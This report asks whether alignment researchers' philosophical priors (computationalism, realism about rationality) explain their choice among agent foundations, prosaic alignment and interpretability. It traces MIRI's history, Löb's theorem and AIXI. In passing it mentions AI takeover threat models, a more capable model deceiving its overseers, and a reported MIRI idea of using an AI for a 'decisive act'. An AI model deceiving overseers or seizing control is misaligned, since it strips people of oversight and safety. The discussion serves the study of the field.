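# How Alignment Researchers' Philosophical Priors Predicted the Agendas They Chose

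## The claim, its terms and what would test it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The concern goes back at least to 1960. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts Norbert Wiener's warning that year that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Few alignment researchers would disagree with him, yet their work varies widely. Some prove theorems about ideal agents that nobody could build. Others train and test existing language models, or study the internals of neural networks to see how they compute.

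One possible explanation is that these researchers already held different philosophical beliefs, which steered their choice of agenda. A researcher who expected intelligence to have a simple mathematical core would look for it, and otherwise would study the complicated details. This explanation is appealing and easy to accept on too little evidence.

### Three research agendas

A research agenda is a chosen set of problems, with methods and a reason for thinking that solving them would help.

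Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, decide and trust its successors. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. A typical question is what could justify an AI system's confidence that a successor it designs will keep the same goals, if the successor is more capable and the system therefore cannot check its reasoning step by step.

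Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI built by scaling known methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions are the reward used to train the first model. Researchers in this area ask, for example, how people can reward the right answer when they cannot tell whether it is right, such as when the answer is a very long program.

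Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it performs well, so the rules it follows are contained in those numbers rather than written by a person. A researcher might ask, for example, which units inside an image classifier respond to ears and snouts, and how later units combine those responses into the label "dog".

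The agendas differ in aim as well as method. The International Conference on Machine Learning position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from the observation that alignment is a relation in which one thing has to match another. It finds three common views of what should match what. Under what it calls Task Reliability, a system's measurable behavior should match its developers' intentions. Under Social Judiciousness, a system deployed in a real society should meet some outside moral standard. Under Takeover Avoidance, the goals of future, very capable systems should not lead those systems to take control from people.

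An advance under one of these ideals can be a setback under another. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But a researcher who fears takeover may object that the same training makes the model more competent, and that a model with a better grasp of its own situation could deceive its overseers more effectively.

The three ideals do not correspond one-to-one with the three agendas. Agent foundations belongs almost entirely to Takeover Avoidance and studies a kind of system that does not exist yet. Prosaic alignment falls under both Task Reliability and Takeover Avoidance. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, under Task Reliability, but they also list Paul Christiano's 2016 essay on prosaic alignment among the first uses of the phrase "AI alignment", which then referred to avoiding takeover.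 Interpretability aims primarily at understanding. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer and Jha, 2024), an informal precursor to the conference paper, lists making an AI's information processing intelligible as a separate problem from avoiding takeover.

Two researchers could agree about everything in the philosophy of mind and still choose different agendas because one of them finds an AI takeover implausible. As Jha and colleagues point out, that is a disagreement about facts, since almost nobody wants a takeover. Such disagreements complicate the claim because it concerns philosophical beliefs, which are more abstract than predictions about the world.

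### Three kinds of philosophical prior

In probability theory, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. In this report, a philosophical prior is a belief about minds, computation or rationality that a researcher held before choosing an agenda and that experiments had not settled.

Beliefs about computation concern what a mind is made of. Computationalism is the view that a mind is a computation, whatever material runs it. A computationalist expects an exact simulation of a brain to think the same thoughts as the brain. This view can easily lead to the hope that studying programs in the abstract will teach us about every possible mind, though many computationalists do not share that hope.

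Beliefs about the self concern what makes something a single agent with its own boundaries and goals. One example is whether a perfect copy of you would make decisions that are in any sense yours. Someone who thinks of the self as a changing collection of habits and impulses, rather than a single decision-maker with settled aims, may doubt that the phrase "the AI's goal" refers to anything definite.

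Beliefs about idealized rationality concern the standard of perfect reasoning and choice against which real minds fall short. The usual candidate is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*) for how much it wants that outcome, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and the sum runs over all outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea cannot satisfy this formula, because no set of numbers fits those preferences. Is that a defect which a smarter mind would repair, or just what minds are like? People who give the first answer have a reason to study the ideal in order to learn about future AI.

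Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, coined the term "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that a simple and powerful theory can capture reasoning and intelligence. Ngo contrasted momentum, for which physicists have a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as real but depends on so much about an organism and its surroundings that no simple equation gives it. A realist thinks intelligence is more like momentum. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, participants in the debate that followed could not agree on what they were disagreeing about, so one should be careful about sorting researchers into realists and the rest.

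### What "predicted" requires

To have predicted a researcher's choice of agenda, and not just accompanied it, a belief has to come before the choice. There should also be a record of the belief from that time, such as an essay, a mailing-list post or a grant application. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2003 that ideal reasoning has a mathematical form and began proving theorems about it in 2006. The belief then came before the work. But if the earliest record of the belief were from 2012, the work could just as easily have led to the belief.

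The belief also has to explain some part of a researcher's choice that more ordinary facts do not. Mathematicians like problems with proofs, students tend to take up what their mentors study, and people go where there is a salary. Anyone who thinks very capable AI is five years away also has a reason to work on existing systems, whatever they believe about the nature of mind. The ideal comparison would be between two people alike in all these respects who differed in the belief and then chose different agendas. Such pairs are hard to find in a small field, and I don't expect any single case to rule out every other explanation.

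The last requirement is that the agenda should change when the belief does. This is probably the most informative of the three, because a person's schooling and temperament stay much the same from one year to the next. It can still mislead, because an impressive new AI system might change someone's philosophy and job prospects at once, or a person might switch agendas for other reasons and revise their philosophy afterwards.

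### One association, three histories

Take an invented survey of 100 alignment researchers, which asks each of them whether a simple mathematical theory of rationality exists to be found.

| | Agent foundations | Other agendas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Doubters | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sixty-four percent of the believers work on agent foundations, compared with 16 percent of the doubters. This is a strong association, and at least three histories could have produced it.

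People may have chosen work that fitted their beliefs. In that case, 32 believers and 8 doubters applied to agent foundations groups, and the groups took them all. Or all 100 people may have applied for the 40 places, with interviewers preferring candidates who already agreed with them. The other 60 then found work elsewhere.

The same numbers could also arise if belief played no part in which agenda people joined. Agent foundations might have taken on 20 believers and 20 doubters, and the other agendas 30 of each. People might then have come to think like their colleagues, with 12 of the doubters in agent foundations becoming believers and 12 of the believers elsewhere becoming doubters.

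| What happened | Applied to agent foundations (believers, doubters) | Joined | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose work that fitted | 32, 8 | 32, 8 | 32, 8 |
| Organizations admitted the like-minded | 50, 50 | 32, 8 | 32, 8 |
| Members adopted local beliefs | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 32, 8 |

A survey taken today would record only what researchers believe now. To tell whether they adopted their organization's beliefs after joining, we would also need to know what they believed when they joined. To separate their choices from the organization's admissions decisions, we would need to know who applied and was rejected. If organizations admitted people who already agreed with them, prior beliefs do predict where researchers ended up, but because of recruiters' choices. If researchers adopted the beliefs around them after joining, their agenda predicted their philosophy, which is the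 reverse of the claim.

Real organizations presumably mix all of these. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes Benjamin Schneider's 1987 model, in which organizations attract and select similar people and lose the misfits. Departures can also produce the table, since a group that starts with 32 believers and 20 doubters matches it after 12 doubters leave. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers within an organization had relatively similar personalities. But research on how organizations socialize their members leads to the same prediction, so the finding does not show which process was at work. Philosophical beliefs may also follow quite a different pattern from personality.

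Economists face a version of this problem. Students of economics and business cooperate less and give less to charity than students in other fields, and researchers have long argued over whether these subjects change students or attract people who already behave this way. *The Cascade Identity* (2026) argues that a full answer requires that something outside students' control assign them to fields, and it uses a Swedish admissions lottery. Alignment has no such lottery, and dated writings from individual careers are a considerably weaker substitute.

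Friendship among researchers makes the claim harder to test. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that without strong assumptions one cannot separate the tendency of similar people to become friends, the influence of friends on each other, and the direct effect of a person's traits on their behavior. When friends share a lasting trait, imitation alone can make that trait correlate with an unrelated choice. Suppose there are two circles of friends, one of believers and one of doubters. One member of each circle picks an agenda by tossing a coin, and the rest copy. If the coins land differently, belief and agenda will match perfectly, even though nobody chose an agenda because of a belief.

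Friends also share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate difficulty. A summer school that taught expected utility and recruited for agent foundations could give its students both the belief and the career.

### Why later recollections are weak evidence

Many researchers have explained, years afterwards, how they came to their agendas. These accounts answer the question directly, but they may be unreliable because of how people remember their own opinions. *Having pity on our victims to save ourselves* summarizes an account by the psychologist Ross, in which people recall a past opinion by starting from their current one and adjusting for how much they think they have changed. On this account, most people assume that attitudes are fairly stable and so overestimate their own consistency. Someone ten years into agent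 foundations could therefore remember a belief picked up on the job as the reason for taking it, which would produce the same pattern the claim predicts.

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, measured such errors by asking chief executives about their firms' current strategies, then asking them two years later what those strategies had been. The later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones 58 percent of the time. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined that study and thought the problem less serious, provided that the questions yield a sufficiently reliable measure. A blog post about how its writer got into the field is unlikely to meet that condition.

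The errors also tend to suit the person remembering. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Germans answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and tried to recall their answers at the end of 2022. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much risk they had perceived and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The bias was greatest among people who saw their vaccination status as part of their identity. In a follow-up, paying people for correct recall reduced the bias, so forgetting cannot fully explain it. Memory can also shift much faster. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 243 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. Afterwards,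 Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, and Trump voters remembered predicting a fairer one. None of these studies tested how scientists remember their reasons for choosing a problem, but a research agenda can become part of a person's identity much as vaccination status can.

There is some direct evidence about scientists' memories. In 1987 the biologist Matthew Meselson told the historian Frederic Holmes about a botched first attempt, thirty years earlier, at a famous experiment on how DNA replicates. Meselson recalled developing a film, seeing three sharp bands and running across the street to a party, yelling. When the films came to light in 1992, none from that attempt showed three bands. The centrifuge log did confirm an imperfect first attempt of the design Meselson remembered. Holmes concludes in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography* that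 memories wrong in detail still hold clues available nowhere else, and that documents from the time also need interpretation.

Telling the same story for years is also weak evidence that a researcher's account is true, because the researcher may have rehearsed it. Atkinson and Sampson (2019), in *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, compared interviews conducted fifteen years apart with members of one genetics group and found some episodes told in almost exactly the same terms. They deliberately left aside whether the stories were true.

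Alignment researchers have already disagreed about what they used to expect. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could follow instructions and answer moral questions sensibly, and some people thought MIRI should therefore admit that alignment was easier than it had expected. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, roughly summarized MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger as replying that the hard part had always been to make an AI care about human values, not to make it understand them. Barnett went back to the texts and argued that MIRI had also expected specifying those values to be difficult. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. MIRI's side cited other old passages. The documents narrowed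 the dispute but didn't end it, because people could read the same sentences in two ways.

A dated text is better evidence than a memory, though it still needs interpreting, and some parts of a retrospective are more reliable than others. If people exaggerate their own consistency, then a researcher's admission of having drifted into an agenda because a friend had a vacancy, or of having once believed the opposite, deserves more weight than a tidy story in which the philosophy came first.

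## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from laws of reasoning to agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He is an unusually good test case for the claim because he had been arguing about minds and machines on public mailing lists since the 1990s, and the archives survive. In his early messages, he expected an AI smarter than people to be moral, denied that consciousness is a computation, and thought the search for a simple theory of intelligence had held the field back. He changed his mind about all of this around the time he turned to the theory of ideal agents.

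### Yudkowsky's beliefs before 2003

In December 1998 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued over whether a superintelligence would behave well. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind could recognize what is good without caring about it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers would get the values wrong, and that their errors might grow as the AI improved itself. An AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to relieve their boredom. He thought it was better to build an AI that would work out the correct moral answers itself.

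Yudkowsky continued to fear badly specified values, but he later gave up the hope that an AI left to itself would find the right values and act on them. While he held that hope, speed made sense, and MIRI's original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible.

Yudkowsky's early view of computation is also the reverse of what one might guess. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he used to believe in "strong AI", a form of computationalism. He had given it up after failing to define, without relying on an observer's interpretation, when a physical process carries out a particular computation. The same month another member of the list set out three claims that are hard to hold together:

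- It is a matter of interpretation whether a system is running a given program.
- Running the right program is enough to create a conscious being.
- It is an objective fact whether a conscious being exists.

In *Re: Computability of consciousness*, Yudkowsky (1999) rejected the claim that the right program is enough for consciousness. By October 2004 he had gone back to computationalism. In *Human mind Turing computable according to Eliezer*, Yudkowsky (2004) guessed that he had changed his mind in late 2002. He thought his mistake had been to see a mysterious gap in his knowledge and look for a mysterious substance to fill it, as biologists once did with the "vital force".

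He worked toward AI throughout the years when he denied that consciousness is computable, so the belief that it is computable cannot be what led him to work on AI. His position was consistent because he held, according to a page on his website, that human thought, at least, was computable.

Yudkowsky did not always believe that intelligence has simple laws. In April 2002 he announced a long paper on how to build a general intelligence, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. It describes intelligence as a system of many specialized parts that depend on each other, as the organs of a body do (Yudkowsky, 2002). He wrote that researchers who hoped to explain it all with one principle suffered from "physics envy", and he blamed them for much of AI's record of failure. "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI," he wrote. He argued that knowing a brain is made of neurons helps about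 as much as knowing a bicycle is made of atoms. At that time he would probably have counted as a skeptic of realism about rationality.

### The change of late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw that the plan, so far as it made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He says he decided to write no code until he understood the problem.

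Yudkowsky (2008) describes the other half of the change in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. He had long known Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but saw it as one useful tool among many. Then he read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem in several legitimate ways, get the same answer each time, and trace other people's contradictory answers to a particular bad step. Yudkowsky came to see probability theory as a set of laws. A mind might have to approximate them to save computing time, but every departure would make its results worse. He threw out his old designs and began studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to agents that reason about themselves and rewrite their own code.

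This fits the claim well, but he wrote it about six years after the event, and he says in the same essay that he cannot remember whether he read Jaynes before or after recognizing his folly. So the belief in laws may not have come first. The 2002 paper does confirm that he held a different view before.

He had also changed his mind about two things at once, coming to believe that reasoning has laws and that superintelligence is dangerous. Someone with only the first belief could have started building a Bayesian AI immediately, while someone with only the second might have campaigned against AI or tried to test designs cautiously. Putting theory first makes most sense for a person who believes both.

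Yudkowsky's later view still allowed him to accept some of the 2002 paper. Thermodynamics limits what any engine can do but doesn't specify how to build one, and laws of reasoning might work similarly. In February 2008 he argued, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian somewhere. Even a very complicated brain could fit that description. He now thought that one should understand the laws of reasoning before designing a machine that reasons.

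### Why the ideal agent came first

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky describes learning to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. Such a process would not check whether its goal was wise unless someone had designed it to. The designers would therefore have to get the goal right and understand what it means for a machine to have a goal.

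Expected utility offers an answer, and coherence arguments are the usual reason for thinking that a very capable AI would conform to it. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a play, a film to a concert, and a play to a film, and would pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to the play. She pays a dollar to swap it for the concert, another to swap the concert for the film, and a third to swap the film for the play. She is back to her original ticket, three dollars poorer, and would make the same trades again. No utility function fits circular preferences like hers, which would require U(play) to be greater than itself.

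John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result in the 1940s. If an agent can rank all its options, including gambles, and its rankings obey a few conditions such as having no cycles, then it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky used this theorem to reason about machines that nobody has built. A machine able to rewrite itself would presumably notice that its cyclic preferences were losing it money and fix them, so it would become more like the ideal agent in the theorem as it got smarter.

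This inference has some weak points. Ann could keep her odd preferences and refuse the third trade once she saw where it led. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of options can also avoid losing money, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. And if "outcomes" can be entire histories of the world, any behavior fits some utility function, even that of a machine that only twitches, so coherence by itself predicts very little. The argument gives a good reason to study expected utility, but a weaker reason to expect advanced AI to maximize it.

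### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

MIRI expected a capable AI to improve itself, or to build a successor that would build another. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. MIRI therefore had reason to seek something as reliable as a mathematical proof. But an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting another agent just like itself.

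The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Lob's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tries to make it accessible. Let T be a formal theory that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Ideally, T would prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed that T proves □P → P only if it already proves P.

To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". Now suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then P". T also proves that it proves S, since it can verify any particular proof. T therefore proves P, and by our first supposition P is true. This reasoning works inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S, and so, by the steps above, it proves P.

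Consider an agent that performs an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor performs an action *b*, then □Safe(*b*), which means that T proves *b* is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that if the successor performs *b*, then *b* is safe.
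3. The missing link is □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), and the agent needs it for every action that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would have to check each action itself in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

If T is consistent, the successor would never perform an action that T cannot prove safe, but the agent cannot prove this. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, because a strong theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor would then need a still weaker theory for its own successor, and after a fixed number of generations the theory could not be weakened further. An agent faces the same difficulty when deciding whether to leave its own code unchanged until tomorrow.

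Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented this as an open problem in 2013. Real AI systems, including today's language models, do not act only on proofs. MIRI thought the problem still mattered because reasoners evidently can trust other reasoners of the same kind, and nobody could explain how an ideal one would do so. Replacing certainty with probability helped somewhat. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a theory can describe its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small error, although no consistent theory of this kind can define its own truth exactly. Ngo has reported a logic professor's opinion that the result belongs in every logic textbook, though this is praise for the mathematics and leaves open whether the result would help anyone align an AI.

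### Soares's test and the rocket dialogue

In 2015, the year he became MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares explained how MIRI picked its problems. It looked for what people would still be unable to solve even if the problem were far simpler. His example was a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter who wanted only to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The programmer would not have to economize on computation or work out what people value, but Soares thought that nobody could write the program even then. It would have to reason about a world that contains it (the problem of embedded agency), keep its concept of diamond as its understanding of physics changed, and trust its successors. He cited chess as a precedent. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, decades before any machine played well.

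Yudkowsky made a similar case in a 2018 dialogue whose characters have rockets but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. A researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth, and a skeptic objects that nobody intends to fly to the Moon in a cannonball. She replies that her colleagues could not yet say where to point a rocket even if there were no wind and the engines never failed.

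These statements explain the method well, but they are less useful as arguments for it. Engineers taught neural networks to recognize dogs without first working out how a computer the size of Jupiter should do it, so chess may be the exception. The rocket dialogue works only if intelligence has an equivalent of Newton's mechanics, which is roughly the claim of realism about rationality. A reader who thinks intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness has no reason to be persuaded. Both texts also appeared years after the institute chose its agenda, so they cannot show what led to that choice.

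In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, called the plan to solve safety first risky. He thought that without a concrete AI design to work on, Yudkowsky would probably miss important things, and that someone else would build the first powerful AI before the theory was finished.

### How MIRI changed course

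MIRI moved its focus to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in clear thinking and in risks to humanity's survival, and agent foundations became its main work only in 2013. In 2017 MIRI turned to new research directions that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it at the center of their work.

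After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and announced this in January 2024. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. Second, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and at a forum in the US Senate the majority leader opened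 by asking those present for their probability of doom.

Neither reason involves a change of mind about the laws of reasoning. One staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best, but that disagreement was also about strategy. The philosophy may explain why MIRI thought agent foundations was the right problem, but expectations about time and difficulty explain much better than the philosophy does why MIRI stopped putting it first.

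### Rival explanations

Some common explanations of research choices do not fit Yudkowsky well. He had no university training to steer him toward theorems and no supervisor whose topic he could inherit. Both money and status were reasons to write code instead. He recalled in 2008 that lay audiences and fellow AI builders wanted to see code, or at least to hear that a person was ready to write some, and that he lost a great deal of standing by admitting he was not ready. Temperament can explain only part of his choice. He says he was a Bayesian by instinct from the beginning, yet for years he used Bayes's rule as a tool and went on designing AI.

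Enjoyment is a more plausible rival explanation for some of the people who joined him. Vladimir Slepnev, an early contributor, has called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and doubts that it has much connection to aligning the AI that companies are building now. He was behind the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs. Two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for such a proof to exist.

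Slepnev became a research associate at MIRI hoping to do decision theory. He found less of the mathematics he liked than he had expected, and the many emails about saving the world overwhelmed him. He left later that year. His account is more believable because it is unflattering to the field. It shows that a person could do excellent work on the agenda without thinking it would help align AI. But Slepnev joined an agenda that already existed, so his enjoyment of it cannot explain why Yudkowsky started it or why MIRI built an organization around it.

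Wei Dai, another early contributor, who proposed updateless decision theory, has raised a different possibility. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) says that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a world-altering AI itself. If so, MIRI may have wanted a theory of ideal agents simply because it needed a design. His evidence includes a 2013 remark by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something functionally equivalent, creating the AI. Dai thinks the plan was bad even given what people knew then, because a small team working fast and in secret could not expect to find every hidden flaw. He points out that cryptographers have found false assumptions in security proofs even after the whole research community had been able to examine them for years.

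People who knew MIRI disagree about how far this was the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered different priorities: technical progress, a public research field, and better judgment among those who would make the big decisions. He was willing to believe that during its years of confidential research MIRI had also thought of building an AI. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, recalled talk of using an AI for some decisive act, such as melting all the world's graphics chips so that nobody could train a dangerous system. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, colleagues told her it had to be something much bigger. She thought it unclear how much of this MIRI meant to do itself.

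Dai later argued that a funder who gave MIRI more money in 2016 would have been paying for an attempt to build such an AI. Ngo, who by then did agent foundations research himself, asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan that year. Dai cited the earlier statements, the lack of a clear retraction, and Taylor's report that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push toward general AI. Ngo also argued that the plan would have done little harm if MIRI had never got past the first step, which was to understand agents rather than to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. If MIRI had succeeded at that step, he thought, it would have understood its situation much better before deciding what to build.

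Ngo defends the plan more than he denies it. But even if Dai is right about MIRI's intentions, they do not explain the turn to theory. Yudkowsky intended to build an AI both in 2001, when he was collecting algorithms, and in the years after 2002, when he was studying decision theory. In between, he changed his mind about what a builder had to understand first and how badly building an AI could go.

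## AIXI: one theory of the ideal agent, several research careers

In 2000, two years before Yudkowsky took up the theory of ideal agents, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined one, called AIXI, in an equation. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and, given unlimited computing power, learns to collect as much reward as it can. Several people who later became prominent in AI safety began by working on AIXI, and all of them thought that mathematics could capture something essential about intelligence. That shared belief cannot explain why one of them co-founded an AI company, another trained models on human feedback, a third analyzed agents' incentives, and a fourth is still trying to repair the theory.

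### How AIXI chooses

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent that picks each action in four steps.

1. It treats every computer program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the environment.
2. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. How much an environment counts therefore depends mostly on the shortest program that produces it.
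3. It drops every program that would have output something different from what it has seen so far.
4. For each available action, it averages the total future reward over the remaining programs by weight, assuming that it will keep choosing well. It takes the action with the highest average.

The second step is a version of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence tests reward following this rule. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

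Suppose AIXI has pressed the left of two buttons three times and received a reward each time. A 10-bit program in which the left button always gives a reward fits this history. So does a 14-bit program in which the left button gives a reward three times and after that only the right button does. The first program is 4 bits shorter, so it gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight. If these were the only two programs remaining, AIXI would give the first a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent, and press the left button again. If that press gave no reward, AIXI would rule out the first program and switch to the right button.

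Nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for finding the shortest one that does a given job. It serves instead as a standard of comparison. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there were strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, though his later review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), described the proofs as partial.

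### Measuring intelligence with the same weights

Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student, worked with him to turn the theory into a measure. An agent π has the intelligence

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Legg and Hutter allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. A chess computer scores badly, because chess is a single and fairly complicated environment and the machine is useless in all the others.

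A toy version has two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the steady one, pressing left in round *k* gives a reward of 2^(−*k*), so the rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the alternating one, the same series of rewards starts in round two, and the agent gets each reward only if it presses a different button from last time. Suppose the shortest program is 2 bits long for the steady environment and 4 bits long for the alternating one, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16.

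| Agent | Reward in steady | Reward in alternating | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Starts left, always switches | 2/3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Starts left, stays if paid, otherwise switches every time | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

The third agent learns from its first press which environment it is in and gets the highest possible score, as AIXI would. But program lengths depend on the programming language. In a language that swapped the two lengths, the first agent would score 0.06 and the second 0.29, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language was simple.

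In 2015 Hutter and another of his students, Jan Leike, showed that a bad choice of language can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarizes their best-known example, the "dogmatic prior". In this example, AIXI uses a language in which a very short program describes a world that stops all rewards forever if the agent departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine earns some reward, AIXI follows it and never discovers that departing from it wouldn't stop the rewards.

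Others object to the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Scoring an agent this way assumes that simple worlds should count for more, and it is hard to see what could justify that assumption except its past success in our own world.

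### Legg: a yardstick for builders

Legg kept working on the theory after co-founding DeepMind in 2010. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which lists DeepMind as Legg's affiliation, Legg and Veness tried to turn the measure into a test that people could run. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, those trying to build general AI would have no reliable way to measure progress. MIRI wanted a formal ideal so that it could understand a machine before building it, whereas Legg wanted one partly to measure progress in building it. His reason fits his 2008 warning to Yudkowsky about working on safety without a concrete design.

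Legg took the danger seriously too. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg had given talks about the risk before founding the company. He says Legg had also recently set up two teams there, one working on the safety of general AI and another trying to build it by training agents to control characters in simulated worlds. In the essay, Ngo accuses alignment researchers of speeding up the technology they feared, so he had a reason to stress that Legg was both worried about general AI and trying to build it, but Legg's published work is consistent with this.

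### Leike: from theorems to human feedback

Leike described his path in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. He became interested in general AI and its safety around 2012, as a master's student working on software verification, and was excited to find that AIXI was a model he could prove things about. Deep learning had not yet taken off, and he could not tell what general AI would look like, so he chose to work on something "more timeless".

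Leike's explanation is a weaker reason to study an ideal agent than realism about rationality would be. A person can study an ideal agent because they think intelligence has a simple core, or because they don't know which real system to study instead. Leike's explanation sounds more like the second, and people with that motive have much less reason to stay once a promising real system appears.

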